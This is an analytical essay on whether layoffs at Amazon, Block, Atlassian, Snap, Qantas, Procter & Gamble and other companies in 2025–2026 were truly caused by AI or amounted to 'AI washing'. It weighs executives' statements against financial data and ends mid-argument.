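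Amazon could afford its staff when it announced the first cuts. Operating income was $17.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025, and sales had grown 12 percent in a year, according to CRN's *Amazon CEO Explains Layoffs, Buying ‘A Lot Of Nvidia,’ AI Chip Innovation*. A year later, profits were higher and the operating margin was the highest in the company's history, but Amazon was now spending more cash than it took in. Free cash flow, the cash left after investment, was minus $42.4 billion over the twelve months to September 2026, compared with plus $14.8 billion over the previous twelve, according to Amazon (2026).

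A rough calculation suggests how much the layoffs could have contributed. Suppose each of the 30,000 jobs cost Amazon $250,000 a year in pay and benefits, which is an assumption and not a reported figure:

30,000 × $250,000 = $7.5 billion a year

That would cover about 3 percent of the $220 billion, or 8 percent of the increase since 2025, so the layoffs can't have paid for much of the data centres. They may still have helped to reassure investors, because a salary reduces profit immediately while the cost of a server is spread over several years. There is also some reason to doubt Jassy's claim that the cuts were "not really financially driven", because Fortune says he has aggressively sought to cut costs since he became chief executive in 2021. In her two messages, Galetti came closest to saying that Amazon was moving money from people to AI when she wrote about shifting resources to the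 "biggest bets".

Amazon's employees do use AI. In August 2026, Galetti (2026) wrote in *I'm an Amazon SVP who hadn't coded in 25 years* that she had produced 100,000 lines of code with it. According to Terkowitz (2026), in *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*, the company revised its expectations of software engineers in October to stress results over the choice of tools. But both articles appeared after the large cuts, and the AI tools of late 2026 are much better than those Amazon had when it planned the cuts, so the articles do not show that AI could do the work of the people dismissed in 2025.

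Amazon's hiring is also evidence against the idea that AI simply replaced its workers. *They come in with an energy and excitement* (Hale, 2026) reports that Amazon planned to take on 11,000 interns and junior staff in 2026. If AI were taking over office work starting with the most junior jobs, as many forecasts assume, Amazon would have little use for so many beginners. But interns are temporary and cheap, so hiring them shows little about whether AI has reduced the need for experienced staff. Jassy's denial is probably still the strongest evidence against the AI explanation, because Amazon sells AI to other companies and could have advertised its products by claiming that they had replaced 14,000 of its own people.

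### Which kind of layoff it was

Losing customers to AI is one of the five situations in which a company might say it is cutting jobs because of AI, but it is easy to rule out for Amazon. Amazon's sales were growing, and its cloud-computing business, Amazon Web Services, was growing even faster because it rents computing power to AI companies. There is also no good evidence that AI was already doing the work of the people Amazon laid off.

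Amazon may have made some of the cuts because it expected AI to replace workers later. Jassy expected AI to reduce the workforce within a few years, which gave the company a reason to start early, particularly if it already thought it had too many managers. His "not right now, at least" suggests that he still expected AI to lead to cuts later. It does not show that he had already cut jobs for that reason, and Galetti did not connect any of the eliminated roles to future automation. The need to pay for AI may also have played a part, though probably a small one given the sums involved.

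Amazon would probably have made most of the cuts without AI. It cut 27,000 jobs in early 2023, when ChatGPT was only a few months old and AI could hardly have been doing that much office work. That was almost as many as the 30,000 it cut in the two later rounds. Jassy's campaign to reduce management layers also began before his AI forecast. We can't tell from these facts how many of the 30,000 jobs would have gone anyway, because a company's reasons for cutting jobs can differ between 2023 and 2025.

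Amazon would be a poor example of AI washing in Altman's sense even if AI had nothing to do with any of its layoffs. AI washing requires a company to blame AI publicly, and Jassy did the opposite. Of the two messages, only the October one comes close to blaming AI, and someone counting employers' stated reasons could reasonably include or exclude those 14,000 cuts. Reporters did most of the linking of the cuts to AI, by setting them beside the June memo.

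A more suspicious reading is that the memo was meant to have this effect. On the day Jassy sent it, Del Rey (2025) described it in *Andy Jassy is the perfect Amazon CEO* as a warning to hundreds of thousands of employees that AI was coming for their jobs, and linked it to a coming period of cost-cutting. If Amazon already wanted to cut jobs, the memo would have prepared people to see the cuts as inevitable without the company ever needing to name AI as the cause. The timing allows for this. Amazon booked severance costs for planned job cuts in the quarter that ended on 30 September, so it had decided on at least some of them within fifteen weeks of the memo.

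But Jassy dropped the AI explanation two days after the layoffs began, which would be odd if he had spent months preparing it as an excuse. He may have changed his mind when the news caused panic about AI and jobs. Even so, the memo would count as AI washing only if the definition includes hints and Jassy did not believe his own forecast. Amazon's staffing plans from before 17 June 2025 would help settle this. If Amazon had already planned the cuts in order to reduce layers of management, the memo would look much more like preparation for an excuse.

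## Block's layoffs and whether AI explains them

Block, the payments company that owns Square and Cash App, openly attributed its layoffs to AI, which Amazon had avoided doing. On 26 February 2026, a week after Altman's interview, its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, announced that AI would let the company shrink to just under 6,000 people. Block had 10,205 employees beforehand, according to NewsX, so it was cutting slightly more than 4,200 jobs, or about 41 percent. Tech Brew (2026) reports that some analysts thought no company in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, had ever cut a larger share of its staff. The American Bazaar (2026) presented Altman's remark about AI washing alongside the cuts, although he made it before Block announced them.

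### "Most companies are late"

Dorsey told investors that "intelligence tools have changed what it means to build and run a company", according to Block's record of the earnings call. He said he thought most companies were late to see this, and he predicted that the majority would make similar changes within a year, by February 2027.

Dorsey gave a second reason in his note to staff, where he credited the tools "paired with smaller and flatter teams" (quoted in FOX 5 NY's *Block layoffs*, 2026). A company can remove layers of management without any AI, as Jassy was trying to do at Amazon. In December 2026, the Spanish outlet Qué! summarised Dorsey's explanation as a chain of command that slowed down information (*Jack Dorsey despidos*, 2026).

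Business was good when he made the announcement. Gross profit, which is revenue minus direct costs, had grown 17 percent in 2025 to $10.36 billion, and 24 percent in the fourth quarter. Net income for that quarter fell from $1.95 billion to $116 million, but bitcoin and tax accounting distorted the comparison, according to Payments Dive.

Block's shares stood at $54.53 before the announcement and reached nearly $69 in after-hours trading (Kurtenbach, 2026). The next day they were up nearly 18 percent, according to *Block CEO Jack Dorsey lays off nearly half of his staff* (Angelo, 2026). Block had about 600 million shares, so this added almost $6 billion to its value. The shares were still higher months later. In Australia, where they also trade, they rose from A$74.86 on 20 February (Google Finance) to A$106 on 3 June (InvestSMART, *Block, Inc.*). In New York they reached $87.63 on 4 November,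 61 percent above their price before the layoffs.

Investors were also reacting to strong results and a higher profit forecast. A smaller wage bill is worth the same to shareholders whether AI or years of overhiring made it possible, so the share price is poor evidence of what caused the layoffs.

### What supports Dorsey's account

Block was profitable and growing, so it was not blaming AI for layoffs caused by losses. But profitable companies can still face pressure from investors. Block had been restructuring since 2024 while its share price lagged, according to Bloomberg's *Jack Dorsey's Block Slashes Nearly Half Its Staff in AI Bet* (2026).

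The main tool Block described was Goose, an AI agent that uses large language models to draft emails, automate workflows and carry out other tasks. Employees had used it for about 18 months, and Block had published its code, so outsiders could try it. Amrita Ahuja, the chief financial and operating officer, said engineers were each shipping over 40 percent more production code than in September. She also said that building a risk model, which used to take a full quarter, had taken a fraction of that time (Estrada, 2026, *Block’s CFO explains the AI leaps over 18 months*).

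Even if these figures are right, they don't justify a cut of this size. To get the same work done after the layoffs, each remaining employee would have to do 70 percent more:

10,205 ÷ 6,000 = 1.7

A 40 percent gain would let Block produce the same amount of code with 29 percent fewer engineers, but Block wanted to produce more than before, and many of its employees did not write code. Ahuja told investors that some automation projects were nearly complete but others were "earlier in their maturity", and she told Estrada that the remaining employees would have more work in the near term. At least some of the layoffs were therefore probably anticipatory, made before the software was ready.

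Still, the size of the cut is some evidence that Dorsey meant what he said. Large cuts are risky for Block because it handles other people's money, and a company that only wanted a fashionable excuse could have made a smaller, safer cut. Ahuja said that senior management had set no percentage target, and that managers had planned the cuts team by team while protecting reliability, compliance and new products. But Dorsey could be sincere and still be wrong. A commentary in Fortune (2026) warned that "big cuts can also be dumb cuts", citing Elon Musk, who dismissed staff at X and then rehired some of them.

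The timing is harder to explain. According to VectorShift's summary of the call, Dorsey said he was acting then because AI models had become far more capable in December. Yet The Block's *Jack Dorsey's Block looking to cut up to 10% of workforce* (2026) reports that in early February Block was warning hundreds of employees, up to 10 percent of staff, that they might lose their jobs in annual performance reviews. AI can't have improved enough in three weeks to turn a 10 percent cut into a 41 percent cut. Ahuja said the decision was not made overnight, so Block was probably already planning the larger cut when it held the reviews.

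### How overstaffed Block was

Block's headcount more than tripled between 2019 and 2022, partly because it bought Afterpay, a lender that lets shoppers pay in instalments.

| Year | Employees | Gross profit per employee |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 3,900 | about $500,000 |
| 2022 | 12,500 | $482,000 |
| 2023 | nearly 13,000 | $578,000 |
| 2024 | about 11,300 | $782,000 |
| 2025 | 10,205 | about $1 million |
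| 2026 (February plan) | just under 6,000 | about $2 million |

The headcounts for 2019 and 2022 come from a critic on X quoted by The American Bazaar. The ratios for 2022 to 2024 come from a newsletter, Sulat's *Block just mass-fired 4,000 people and called it progress*. The 2024 headcount is that year's gross profit divided by that year's ratio. Ahuja gave the other ratios.

Dorsey had said that Block was too big. In late 2023 he told staff that the company's growth "has far outpaced" that of its business and revenue, as Fortune (2024) reports, and he capped headcount. Block cut about 1,000 jobs in January 2024 and 931 in March 2025. The short seller Hindenburg Research had already questioned the company's cost structure in March 2023, according to Sulat.

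When critics blamed the 2026 layoffs on overhiring, Dorsey partly agreed. He wrote on X that Block had "over-hired during COVID", in part because it built separate organisations for Square and Cash App, but that it had corrected this in 2024. He said that blaming overhiring alone "misses all the complexity", because Block had also expanded into lending and banking. His answer is reasonable, but merging two organisations doesn't necessarily remove all the surplus staff, and Block was still cutting jobs in 2025.

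Ahuja answered, "I don't think this is about bloat". She pointed out that gross profit per employee had barely changed while the company grew to 13,000 people, and had risen as staff used more AI. But the forecast of $2 million per employee for 2026 mostly reflects the layoffs themselves, so it isn't evidence that AI made them possible. If Block had kept all 10,205 employees and earned the $12.2 billion in gross profit it was forecasting, the figure would have been about $1.2 million. *Why Block’s COO is tracking ‘gross profit per employee’* (Estrada, 2026) cautions that market conditions, new products and cost control also affect the ratio.

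The earlier rise is more informative, but it began in 2023, before Block started developing Goose in early 2024. At its investor day, Block (2025) called its reorganisation, or "functionalization", a key driver of its progress since 2022. So Block had credited much of this improvement to reorganisation before Ahuja used it as evidence of AI's effect.

Overhiring can't explain everything either. If Block had only undone its pandemic hiring, gross profit per employee should have returned to roughly its 2019 level, but by 2025 it was twice as high. Inflation explains a little of the difference, and lending probably explains much more, because a lender can increase its loans without hiring in proportion. AI may explain some of the rest.

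Block's past layoffs allow a rough guess at how many of the 4,200 jobs it would have cut anyway. It had been cutting about 1,000 a year, and the performance reviews in February put roughly the same number at risk. If it would have cut another 1,000 in 2026 without AI, then:

1,000 ÷ 4,200 = 24 percent

On that assumption, about a quarter of the announced cut was AI washing in Altman's sense. The share may be lower if managers were already counting on AI when they planned the reviews. It may be much higher if Block had far more surplus staff than it had been willing to cut before. Cutting 1,000 jobs a year, Block would have reached 6,000 employees around 2030 without AI, so someone looking that far ahead could say that AI only brought the cuts forward.

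### What employees thought of the tools

Several current and former Block employees doubted that AI could do the work. A current employee who helps colleagues use the tools told The Guardian that about 95 percent of AI-generated code still needed human changes. "We're just not there yet," he said, as quoted in HCAMag's *Inside Block's major lay-off*. Another called the layoffs "posturing for the market". Aaron Zamost, who ran communications at the company from 2015 to 2020, said AI could not handle all the roles he had heard Block was cutting, according to AI Productivity's *Block Workers Push Back*.

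Even with the 95 percent figure, the tools could save a lot of work, because correcting a draft can be much faster than writing the code from scratch. But Block still needed engineers to do the editing. Zamost had left six years earlier and was relying on what he had heard, but his point is hard to dispute, since the roles ranged well beyond programming.

Bersin (2026) writes in *Is Block's Decision To Layoff 40% of Its Workforce A Bellwether* that Business Insider interviewed seven employees, and none clearly understood how the new way of working would come about. Bersin, a human resources analyst, suspects that many companies use AI as an excuse for tightening performance management. His suspicion fits the reviews Block was carrying out that month. The employees' confusion also suggests that Block cut the jobs before working out how to reorganise the work, though seven people are a small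 sample and senior managers may have known more.

Fortune (2026) reports that one of the people Block dismissed had joined only weeks earlier to work on Goose. AI is unlikely to have taken over her job in that time. It looks more like Block was hiring for one plan while preparing another.

### Results since February

In a May letter to shareholders, Block reported that its engineers were each making over 2.5 times as many production code changes in mid-April as in January (*Form 8-K*, 2026). It also reported that incidents after a code change were over 70 percent less frequent than a year earlier, and that an internal tool called Builderbot was making 15 percent of production code changes, with people only approving the release.

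These are the company's own figures, and they may overstate its improvement. Engineers can make more changes by making smaller ones. The average also rises if the least productive engineers leave, even if the rest work no faster. The incident rate counts problems per change, so total problems could still rise if engineers made many more changes. Block credited the improvement partly to broader reliability work. It also reported that all its employees used AI, but this shows little about how useful the tools were, because Block had made their use compulsory, according to Tangermann's *Jack Dorsey’s New Company Falling Apart*.

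Still, the figures make it unlikely that the layoffs crippled Block's engineering. In August, Dorsey said the company was developing and shipping products faster than before and that other businesses could copy its approach (Adams, 2026, *Block's Dorsey evangelizes AI reorganization for financial services*).

Gross profit also rose in the third quarter, to $3.24 billion, 22 percent more than a year earlier. Adjusted operating income, which leaves out restructuring and legal charges, rose 92 percent to $923 million. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Block (XYZ) Q3 2026* (2026) attributes the rise almost entirely to lending through Cash App, but this understates the effect of the layoffs. Block expected them to save $800 million to $900 million a year, or $200 million to $225 million a quarter, which is about half of the $443 million increase in adjusted operating income.

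Spending on product development fell much less than headcount. It was $636 million in the third quarter, down 11 percent from a year earlier, according to 蕃新聞's *金融科技巨頭單季毛利衝 32 億美元 多西推企業 AI 搶市* (2026). This may be partly because Block was spending more on computing. In May it said that higher software and cloud costs had offset some of the savings on staff. Lower spending and higher profit could mean that AI was filling the gap left by the dismissed workers, as the article infers, or that Block had simply employed too many people.

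Losses on loans and transactions rose 66 percent in the third quarter, while consumer lending grew 40 percent, which may be a sign that Block laid off too many of its risk staff. But the gap was wider in the first quarter, before most of the effects of the layoffs, when losses rose 195 percent and lending 82 percent. Block had also warned in February that it was deliberately lending to new customers who default more often.

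Dorsey now has a commercial reason to keep attributing the layoffs to AI. In November, Block launched Builderlab, which sells other companies the tools Block developed for its own staff. The pitch "We built it because we needed it" is much stronger if the tools helped replace 4,000 people than if Block cut those people because they had too little to do.

### The November cuts and the missing records

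Dorsey had justified making a single large cut by saying that repeated rounds were "destructive to morale". On 4 November 2026, Block began another round. It did not disclose how many jobs it was cutting, according to Baller Alert's *Block Layoffs Continue as Jack Dorsey Cuts Jobs Again*, which draws on documents seen by Business Insider. The cuts affected customer operations, risk operations, and learning and content. The notice to staff referred to "using better tools to handle routine tasks" but did not name AI. Block's shares rose 15.3 percent that day, but the company had published its results the evening before, and SmartArena's *Block* (2026) cautions against attributing the rise to any single event.

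November's smaller round of cuts looks more like AI displacement than February's larger one. Block had already cut more than 40 percent of its staff by then, so overhiring is a weaker explanation, and AI handles routine customer queries fairly well. Yet a count of AI layoffs based on employers' stated reasons might well include February's cuts and omit November's.

Good results after February don't show what caused that cut. Block should do well with 6,000 people if AI took over the work of the other 4,200, or if the company hadn't needed those 4,200 in the first place. Bad results would have been more informative, because they would have been evidence against both explanations.

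Rehiring would help to separate the two explanations, that AI replaced the workers or that they were surplus. Ahuja said in March that Block had no hard cap on headcount and expected to hire in sales and AI engineering, and it expanded its field sales team. Those hires are consistent with her account, because she never claimed that AI could do that work. If Block refilled the jobs it had cut, or gave the work to contractors, that would suggest that AI had not replaced those workers and that they had not been surplus.

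Records of the work itself would be better still. For each team, Block could compare how many customer queries, risk reviews or code changes people handled before February with how many AI handles now. A team's cuts would reflect displacement if AI had taken over most of its work, or overhiring if the team had never had enough work to do. In its May letter, Block gave figures of this kind only for code. Besides Builderbot's 15 percent, it reported that AI tools reviewed over 90 percent of proposed production code changes in early April. The team-by-team plans that Ahuja described should also show how much work managers expected AI to take over. Any staffing plans from before December 2025 would show how many jobs Block meant to cut before the models improved.

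## Later cuts at Atlassian, Snap, Qantas and Procter and Gamble

Dorsey claimed that AI had changed how many people a company needs. Most executives who announced large cuts later in 2026 were more cautious. They cited AI alongside ordinary financial goals or said its effects would come later, which makes their explanations harder to refute than Dorsey's.

### Atlassian

Atlassian, an Australian company that sells collaboration software, announced on 11 March that it would cut about 1,600 jobs, a tenth of its workforce. According to UC Today, chief executive Mike Cannon-Brookes told staff it would be "disingenuous" to deny that AI affects which skills Atlassian needs and how many people it needs in some areas. But he did not claim that AI had taken over the work of 1,600 people. He wrote that Atlassian was making the cuts "to self-fund further investment in AI and enterprise sales" and to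 strengthen its finances, according to LexisNexis. Jones, in *Atlassian Cuts 1,600 Jobs to Self-Fund AI and Enterprise Push*, adds that the company wanted to reach sustained profitability sooner.

Atlassian said it was cutting staff partly to pay for AI. Sophia Velastegui, a former chief AI officer at Microsoft, told Axios that layoffs can offset the high cost of AI, but also that AI was becoming the convenient explanation for any cut. Atlassian's statement is consistent with both points. A software company may want a bigger sales team and higher profits whether or not AI exists, and Cannon-Brookes did not say how much of the cut was for each goal.

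Atlassian had not yet lost its customers to AI. Its cloud revenue had grown 26 percent in a year to about $1.07 billion, according to longform.social's *Atlassian cuts 1,600 jobs to fund AI and enterprise expansion* (2026). But its shares had lost more than half their value since January because investors feared that AI agents would make software like Atlassian's obsolete, according to The Next Web's *Atlassian is cutting 1,600 jobs and replacing its CTO*.

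Even if Atlassian cut jobs only to win back investors, and no software there could do any of the work, the layoffs would not be AI washing in Altman's sense. The investors had left because of AI, and without it the company would have been under much less pressure. But Bloomberg's *Atlassian to Reduce 1,600 Jobs in the Latest AI-Linked Cuts* (2026) also mentions a slowdown in the industry after the pandemic, which would have put pressure on Atlassian without any AI.

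More than 900 of the 1,600 jobs were in software research and development, according to Tech Newsday's *Atlassian cuts 10% of workforce as company restructures around AI* (2026). Cannon-Brookes had earlier argued that Atlassian would employ more engineers in five years. That could still happen if the company later hires engineers with different skills. Its accounts should eventually show whether spending on AI rose by roughly as much as the wage bill fell, but this will take a while because Atlassian expected to spend $225 million to $236 million on the layoffs and on giving up office space before it saved anything.

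### Snap

Snap, which owns Snapchat, announced its layoffs on 15 April. In *Organizational Changes at Snap* (2026), chief executive Evan Spiegel told staff that about 1,000 people would leave, "including 16% of our full time employees", and that Snap would close more than 300 open roles. Snap had 5,261 full-time employees at the end of 2025, according to Fortune's *Snap to cut about 1,000 jobs* (2026), so 16 percent is about 840 people. The rest were presumably contractors or part-time staff, though many reports treated the 1,000 as 16 percent of the workforce.

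Unlike Block, Snap was not yet making a net profit. Levine (2026) reports in *Snap to Cut 16% of Its Workforce in Quest for Profitability* that Snap's revenue rose 12 percent to $1.53 billion in the first quarter, but that user growth had slowed. Spiegel expected the changes to lower annual costs by more than $500 million and give Snap "a clearer path to net-income profitability".

He mentioned AI only after that. He wrote that it let teams do less repetitive work and move faster, and that small groups using AI had made progress on advertising and on Snapchat+, the paid version of the app. In the letter, he gives cost as the reason for making Snap smaller, and AI mainly as the reason a smaller Snap could cope. Fortune quotes an explanation from Snap's regulatory filing that refers to "increased operational efficiencies" and does not mention AI. The Next Web's *Snap cuts 1,000 jobs as Spiegel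 bets AI can do the work* (2026) goes further than the letter by saying that Spiegel framed AI as the justification.

The same article reports that Irenic Capital Management, an activist investor (one that buys shares to press for changes), had publicly urged Snap to eliminate about 1,000 roles. Snap cut almost exactly that number. Outsiders rarely see such a specific proposal before a layoff, and the match is fairly good evidence that Snap would have made large cuts for financial reasons alone. It isn't conclusive, because Irenic may have been counting on AI to make up for the missing staff, and Spiegel might have resisted the pressure if he had thought the remaining teams could not manage.

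If the pressure to cut costs was enough by itself, Snap would probably have made most of these layoffs without AI. But the layoffs are a weak example of AI washing, because Spiegel only partly blamed AI and was quite open about Snap's need for profit.

### Qantas and the work that went to India

On 10 November, the Australian airline Qantas said it would cut about 850 office jobs, or 3 percent of its staff in Australia, and hand the work to the consulting firm Accenture, which will do most of it in India. The first changes, in finance, procurement, human resources and marketing, are due by mid-2027, and automation and AI will transform the services further "over time", according to Xinhua's *Qantas says 850 jobs to be affected by outsourcing deal* (2026).

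Chief executive Vanessa Hudson still gave AI a prominent place in her explanation. The New Daily's *Union slams 'chilling' Qantas decision to cut 850 jobs* (2026) reports that she told staff the speed of change was "unprecedented" and that "standing still is not an option for us". She also wrote that the changes were about "becoming more efficient". Qantas had good reason to want greater efficiency, since its annual profit had fallen by about a fifth, to A$1.3 billion, and it had cancelled a share buyback as fuel prices soared.

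Jose and Chen (2026) report in *Australian companies face ‘AI washing’ claims after wave of job cuts, offshoring* that the Australian Services Union accused Qantas of "using AI to launder their cuts to Australian jobs". The country's main union federation was also worried that companies were using AI as cover. Uri Gal, a professor at the University of Sydney Business School, thought the cuts looked like conventional outsourcing. He asked why Qantas first needed to transfer the work to another group of employees if AI was making the jobs redundant. A Qantas spokesperson said the airline would keep consulting the unions and was focused on redeploying staff, but did not respond to the concerns about AI washing.

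Relations with the union were already poor. In August, when the press reported that up to 1,000 jobs might go to India, Qantas said it was in early talks with Accenture and had made no decisions, according to Information Age's *Qantas denies 1,000 job outsourcing reports*. The union says Qantas also told it then that there was no plan to move any Australian jobs overseas. Qantas now says it never gave assurances that jobs would not move.

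A reasonable reply to Gal is that outsourcing and automation can be two stages of one plan. Qantas runs more than 1,000 old applications that do not work well together, according to IANS's *Qantas to cut 850 jobs, shift roles to India* (2026). AI agents would struggle to process invoices across them. A contractor that has done similar work for other airlines could first standardise the work and then automate it. Hudson said Qantas could not hire people with the necessary data and AI skills quickly enough. According to Novaknown's *Qantas Hands 850 Office Jobs to Accenture's Teams in India* (2026), a column in the Australian Financial Review described offshoring first and automating later as increasingly common in corporate Australia.

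Novaknown objects that the reply explains why Qantas might want Accenture's engineers, but not why it needs people in India to do the procurement. The obvious answer is lower wages, which would save Qantas money even if the automation never arrived. The supermarket chain Coles shows that a company can want such a deal for that reason alone. In August it moved several hundred jobs, in much the same departments, mostly to India through Accenture, and explained that "Maintaining our cost leadership is critical".

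The contract between Qantas and Accenture would help show whether there is a single plan. If Qantas pays for each person Accenture assigns to the work, Accenture loses revenue whenever it automates a job. If the price falls on a fixed schedule, Accenture has to automate or find other savings, and Qantas has evidently built the second stage into the deal. But Qantas has not published the contract's value, the expected savings, or how many of the 850 roles software will replace.

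On the available evidence, the Qantas cuts are mainly offshoring, and at least part of Hudson's explanation looks like AI washing. The union's charge is still a little too strong, because Qantas openly announced the move to India in the same statement and said that the AI would come later. Forrester's definition of AI washing, which covers companies that attribute financially motivated cuts to future AI, fits better than Altman's, because nobody outside Qantas knows whether it would have signed this deal without the prospect of automation.

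If Accenture automates the work in 2029, Qantas may appear to have been right. But the people who lose their jobs to AI then will mostly be Accenture's employees in India, as the staff in Sydney will have lost theirs to cheaper labour two years earlier.

### Procter & Gamble's plan for 2030

Procter & Gamble (P&G), the American maker of household goods, told investors on 19 November that it would cut 20 to 30 percent of its product-supply jobs (manufacturing and logistics), including contractors, by 2030. Morningstar's *P&G to Cut Up to 30% of Product-Supply Workers Amid Automation Push* (2026) reports that the cuts are part of a long-running effort to lower supply-chain costs, and that the chief product supply officer, Luc Reynaert, said the work was becoming more automated.

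P&G did not say how many people this meant. It had earlier said that the affected areas employed 52,000 people in 35 countries, according to APA's *Procter & Gamble will bis 2030 durch Jobabbau 10 Mrd. sparen* (2026). That would make the cut roughly 10,400 to 15,600 jobs, not counting contractors. Sellers (2026), in *P&G's automation push puts up to 30% of supply jobs at risk*, reaches a similar estimate from P&G's annual report and concludes that automation and cost pressure both appear to be causes of the cut. P&G expects higher commodity costs to reduce its after-tax profit by about $1.4 billion in the current financial year alone.

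Nobody can yet say whether P&G's explanation is true, because it is a plan, and P&G can adjust the cuts as it learns whether the automation works. HP's target for 2028 has the same problem, but P&G's is vaguer. The difference between 20 and 30 percent is about 5,000 jobs, so P&G could say it had met its target even if a large part of the automation failed.

P&G might not need to dismiss many people. The cut amounts to between 5 and 9 percent of the workforce a year over four years. Factory workers retire and resign all the time, and P&G could reach much of its target by not replacing them. Automation might be the reason the company could leave those jobs empty, but no one could identify a particular worker whom a machine had replaced.

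Other things will also change how many workers P&G needs by 2030. It may sell brands, close plants or lose customers. It was already cutting jobs before it set this target. In June 2025 it announced that it would cut up to 7,000 non-manufacturing roles within two years, and P&G (2025) listed automation as one of several reasons, along with broader roles and smaller teams. A company that misses its automation goals but meets its job target through closures could still call its plan a success.

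The best check would be to compare plants. If P&G published staffing and output for each one, outsiders could see whether, at the same level of production, jobs fell faster where it had installed the new systems. P&G would need to name those plants in advance so that it couldn't pick the most flattering ones afterwards. It hasn't said which plants, countries or kinds of job the plan covers. Even this comparison would measure the effect of all automation, including robots and conveyor belts that have little to do with recent AI. Anyone who counts layoffs by employers' stated reasons will have to decide whether to include such a plan in the AI total.

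### When executives deny that AI is the cause

By August, some executives had begun to play down AI's role in their layoffs, according to Axios' *CEOs shift messaging around AI and layoffs* (2026). Kruti Patel Goyal, chief executive of the online marketplace Etsy, said that 220 job cuts "weren't driven by AI". Jack Conte of Patreon, where fans pay artists directly, said his decision to cut 20 percent of the staff was not based on a belief that AI could replace humans. Amy Coleman, Microsoft's chief people officer, said AI was not replacing the 4,800 roles eliminated there in July. All three added that AI was changing how their companies worked or which skills they needed.

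Axios contrasts these statements with earlier boasts, such as a 2024 claim by Klarna, a Swedish payments company, that its AI assistant did the work of 700 full-time agents. This is thin evidence of a general change of tone, because the companies are different and Axios doesn't show any executive changing position. Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, had announced "AI-native" teams along with about 700 job cuts as recently as May, and Qantas invoked AI three months after the article appeared. But Etsy, at least, had chosen its words carefully. A spokesperson told Axios that the company wanted to "acknowledge those two truths": it was not replacing people, and it needed new skills as AI spread.

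A denial like this can be accurate and still mislead. Imagine a team of ten in which AI takes over a tenth of everybody's work. The company can now manage with nine people:

10 × (1 − 0.1) = 9

If AI does a tenth of the work of each of ten people with the same duties, their employer needs only nine of them. It could dismiss the tenth and truthfully say that it had not swapped anyone for software, since that person still did nine-tenths of the job without AI. But this is still displacement, because AI is the reason the company needs one person fewer. A company that dismisses people to pay for data centres could also truthfully say that it had not swapped anyone for software.

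Quasa's *CEOs Distance AI From Layoffs as Cited Cuts Persist* (2026) reports that Etsy redesigned roles, mostly in product development and engineering, and then assessed employees against the new requirements. If AI was one reason the requirements changed, some people lost their jobs partly because of it, even though no software took over their work. Quasa notes that the denials do not rule out such indirect effects.

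Coleman's denial deserves some credit, as Jassy's did at Amazon, because Microsoft also sells AI. But by the time she spoke, the public had become much more anxious about AI. In a CBS News and YouGov poll that August, 61 percent of American adults expected AI to mean fewer economic opportunities for most people. A company that wanted to avoid public anger had good reason to play down AI's part in its layoffs, whatever that part was.

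False denials that AI caused layoffs may also be harder to catch than false claims that it did. An analyst like Gownder can ask a company that says AI replaced its staff to show him the system doing their work, but he has no system to inspect when a company denies that AI played a part. If the denial is false, the people laid off may look for the same kind of job elsewhere without knowing that other employers are about to need fewer people for it too.

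## What a company gains and risks by blaming AI

The most common explanation of AI washing is that blaming AI for layoffs pleases investors. But a company can avoid some public anger by denying that AI was the cause.

### The argument from incentives

When a company cuts jobs, investors depend largely on its managers to learn why. If demand is weak, the company will probably earn less in future. If it hired too many people, its managers made an expensive mistake and may make another. But if AI lets the company do the same work with fewer people, its costs fall and its business is as healthy as before. A company with weak demand or too many staff therefore has a reason to blame AI, as long as investors can't tell the difference.

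Peter Cappelli, a management professor at the Wharton School, bases his accusation on the wording of layoff announcements. He says the headline blames AI, but the company says only that it expects AI to cover the work. "They're just hoping," he told Lichtenberg (2026) in *AI layoffs are looking more and more like corporate fiction*, and he thinks companies say it because they believe investors want to hear it. He gave the same explanation in November in CFO Brew's *‘AI-related’ layoffs may not be all they appear*. But a company that does hope AI will cover the work is making an anticipatory layoff, which is not AI washing in Altman's sense. Cappelli's accusation therefore depends on his view of the companies' motives, which he can't observe.

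Other versions differ mainly in what companies are supposedly hiding. Gimbel, of the Yale Budget Lab, suspects weak margins and revenue, while Oxford Economics mentions both weak demand and overhiring. A company may also want to hide a failed product. Meta said in March that it would close its virtual-world platform Horizon, and the division behind it had 15,000 employees in January. An article from the University of Sydney (2026) suggests that Meta may be presenting such failures as productivity gains from AI, but acknowledges that outsiders do not know in detail which jobs Meta is cutting.

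Andreessen makes the most sweeping claim. He said in March that most large companies were overstaffed by 50 percent and many by 75 percent, according to Angelo (2026), in *Marc Andreessen says AI layoffs are a farce*. If "overstaffed by 75 percent" means that a company has 175 employees for every 100 it needs, it could dismiss 43 percent of them:

75 ÷ 175 = 43 percent

That is close to the share Block cut. But Andreessen offered no data in the remarks Angelo quotes, and it is hard to see why so many companies would pay so many people they didn't need. Managers may have kept those people because large layoffs are unpopular and there was no good excuse for them before AI.

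Altman's definition would leave out a case where managers had too many staff but would not have dared to dismiss them without AI as an excuse. These are not layoffs they would "otherwise do", even though no AI system has taken over any of the work. Most people would still call this AI washing, and it would be odd to exempt it, because the public explanation is false.

Andreessen also said that until December AI was "not actually good enough" to do any of the jobs companies were cutting. That claim is probably too strong for customer support, where Salesforce was already using AI agents in 2025, and it doesn't cover cuts that companies planned after December. Angelo cites an Anthropic study which found that AI could in theory do most tasks in engineering, law, finance and business, but this doesn't refute Andreessen, because a company can't replace anyone with a system it hasn't installed.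 Andreessen has a stake in the question because his firm invests in technology companies, and he dismisses the whole idea of AI displacing labour as "100% incorrect".

Managers may also blame AI to justify what they have spent on it. Zhao, another expert CFO Brew interviewed, said executives are under pressure to show that they are getting value from AI. Mark Ma, a business professor at the University of Pittsburgh, and his colleagues studied US public companies over five years and found that announcements of AI investment and AI-related job cuts rose together. In Ma (2026), *90% of executives say AI hasn't boosted productivity*, he interprets this as a strategy, since cutting the wage bill is a quick way to show a return. But the two would also have risen together if AI had become better at the work.

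Some of the benefits are unrelated to investors. Jason Schloetzer, a professor at Georgetown University's business school, told Quartz that it is psychologically easier to blame a layoff on technological change than on incompetent leadership. That would tempt the owner of a private company as much as the chief executive of a listed one.

### Why disbelief may not stop the practice

If every company blames AI, investors should stop believing it. Cappelli says something similar happened a few decades ago. Share prices used to rise when companies announced job cuts, so some companies announced "phantom layoffs" that they never carried out. Investors eventually noticed, and prices stopped rising after such announcements.

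But a company may still gain from an excuse that investors only half believe. Suppose 100 companies announce layoffs and AI is really saving money at 20 of them. If investors knew the truth, shares in those 20 would rise by 5 percent and shares in the other 80 would fall by 5 percent. If all 100 blame AI, investors can't tell them apart and can only apply the average:

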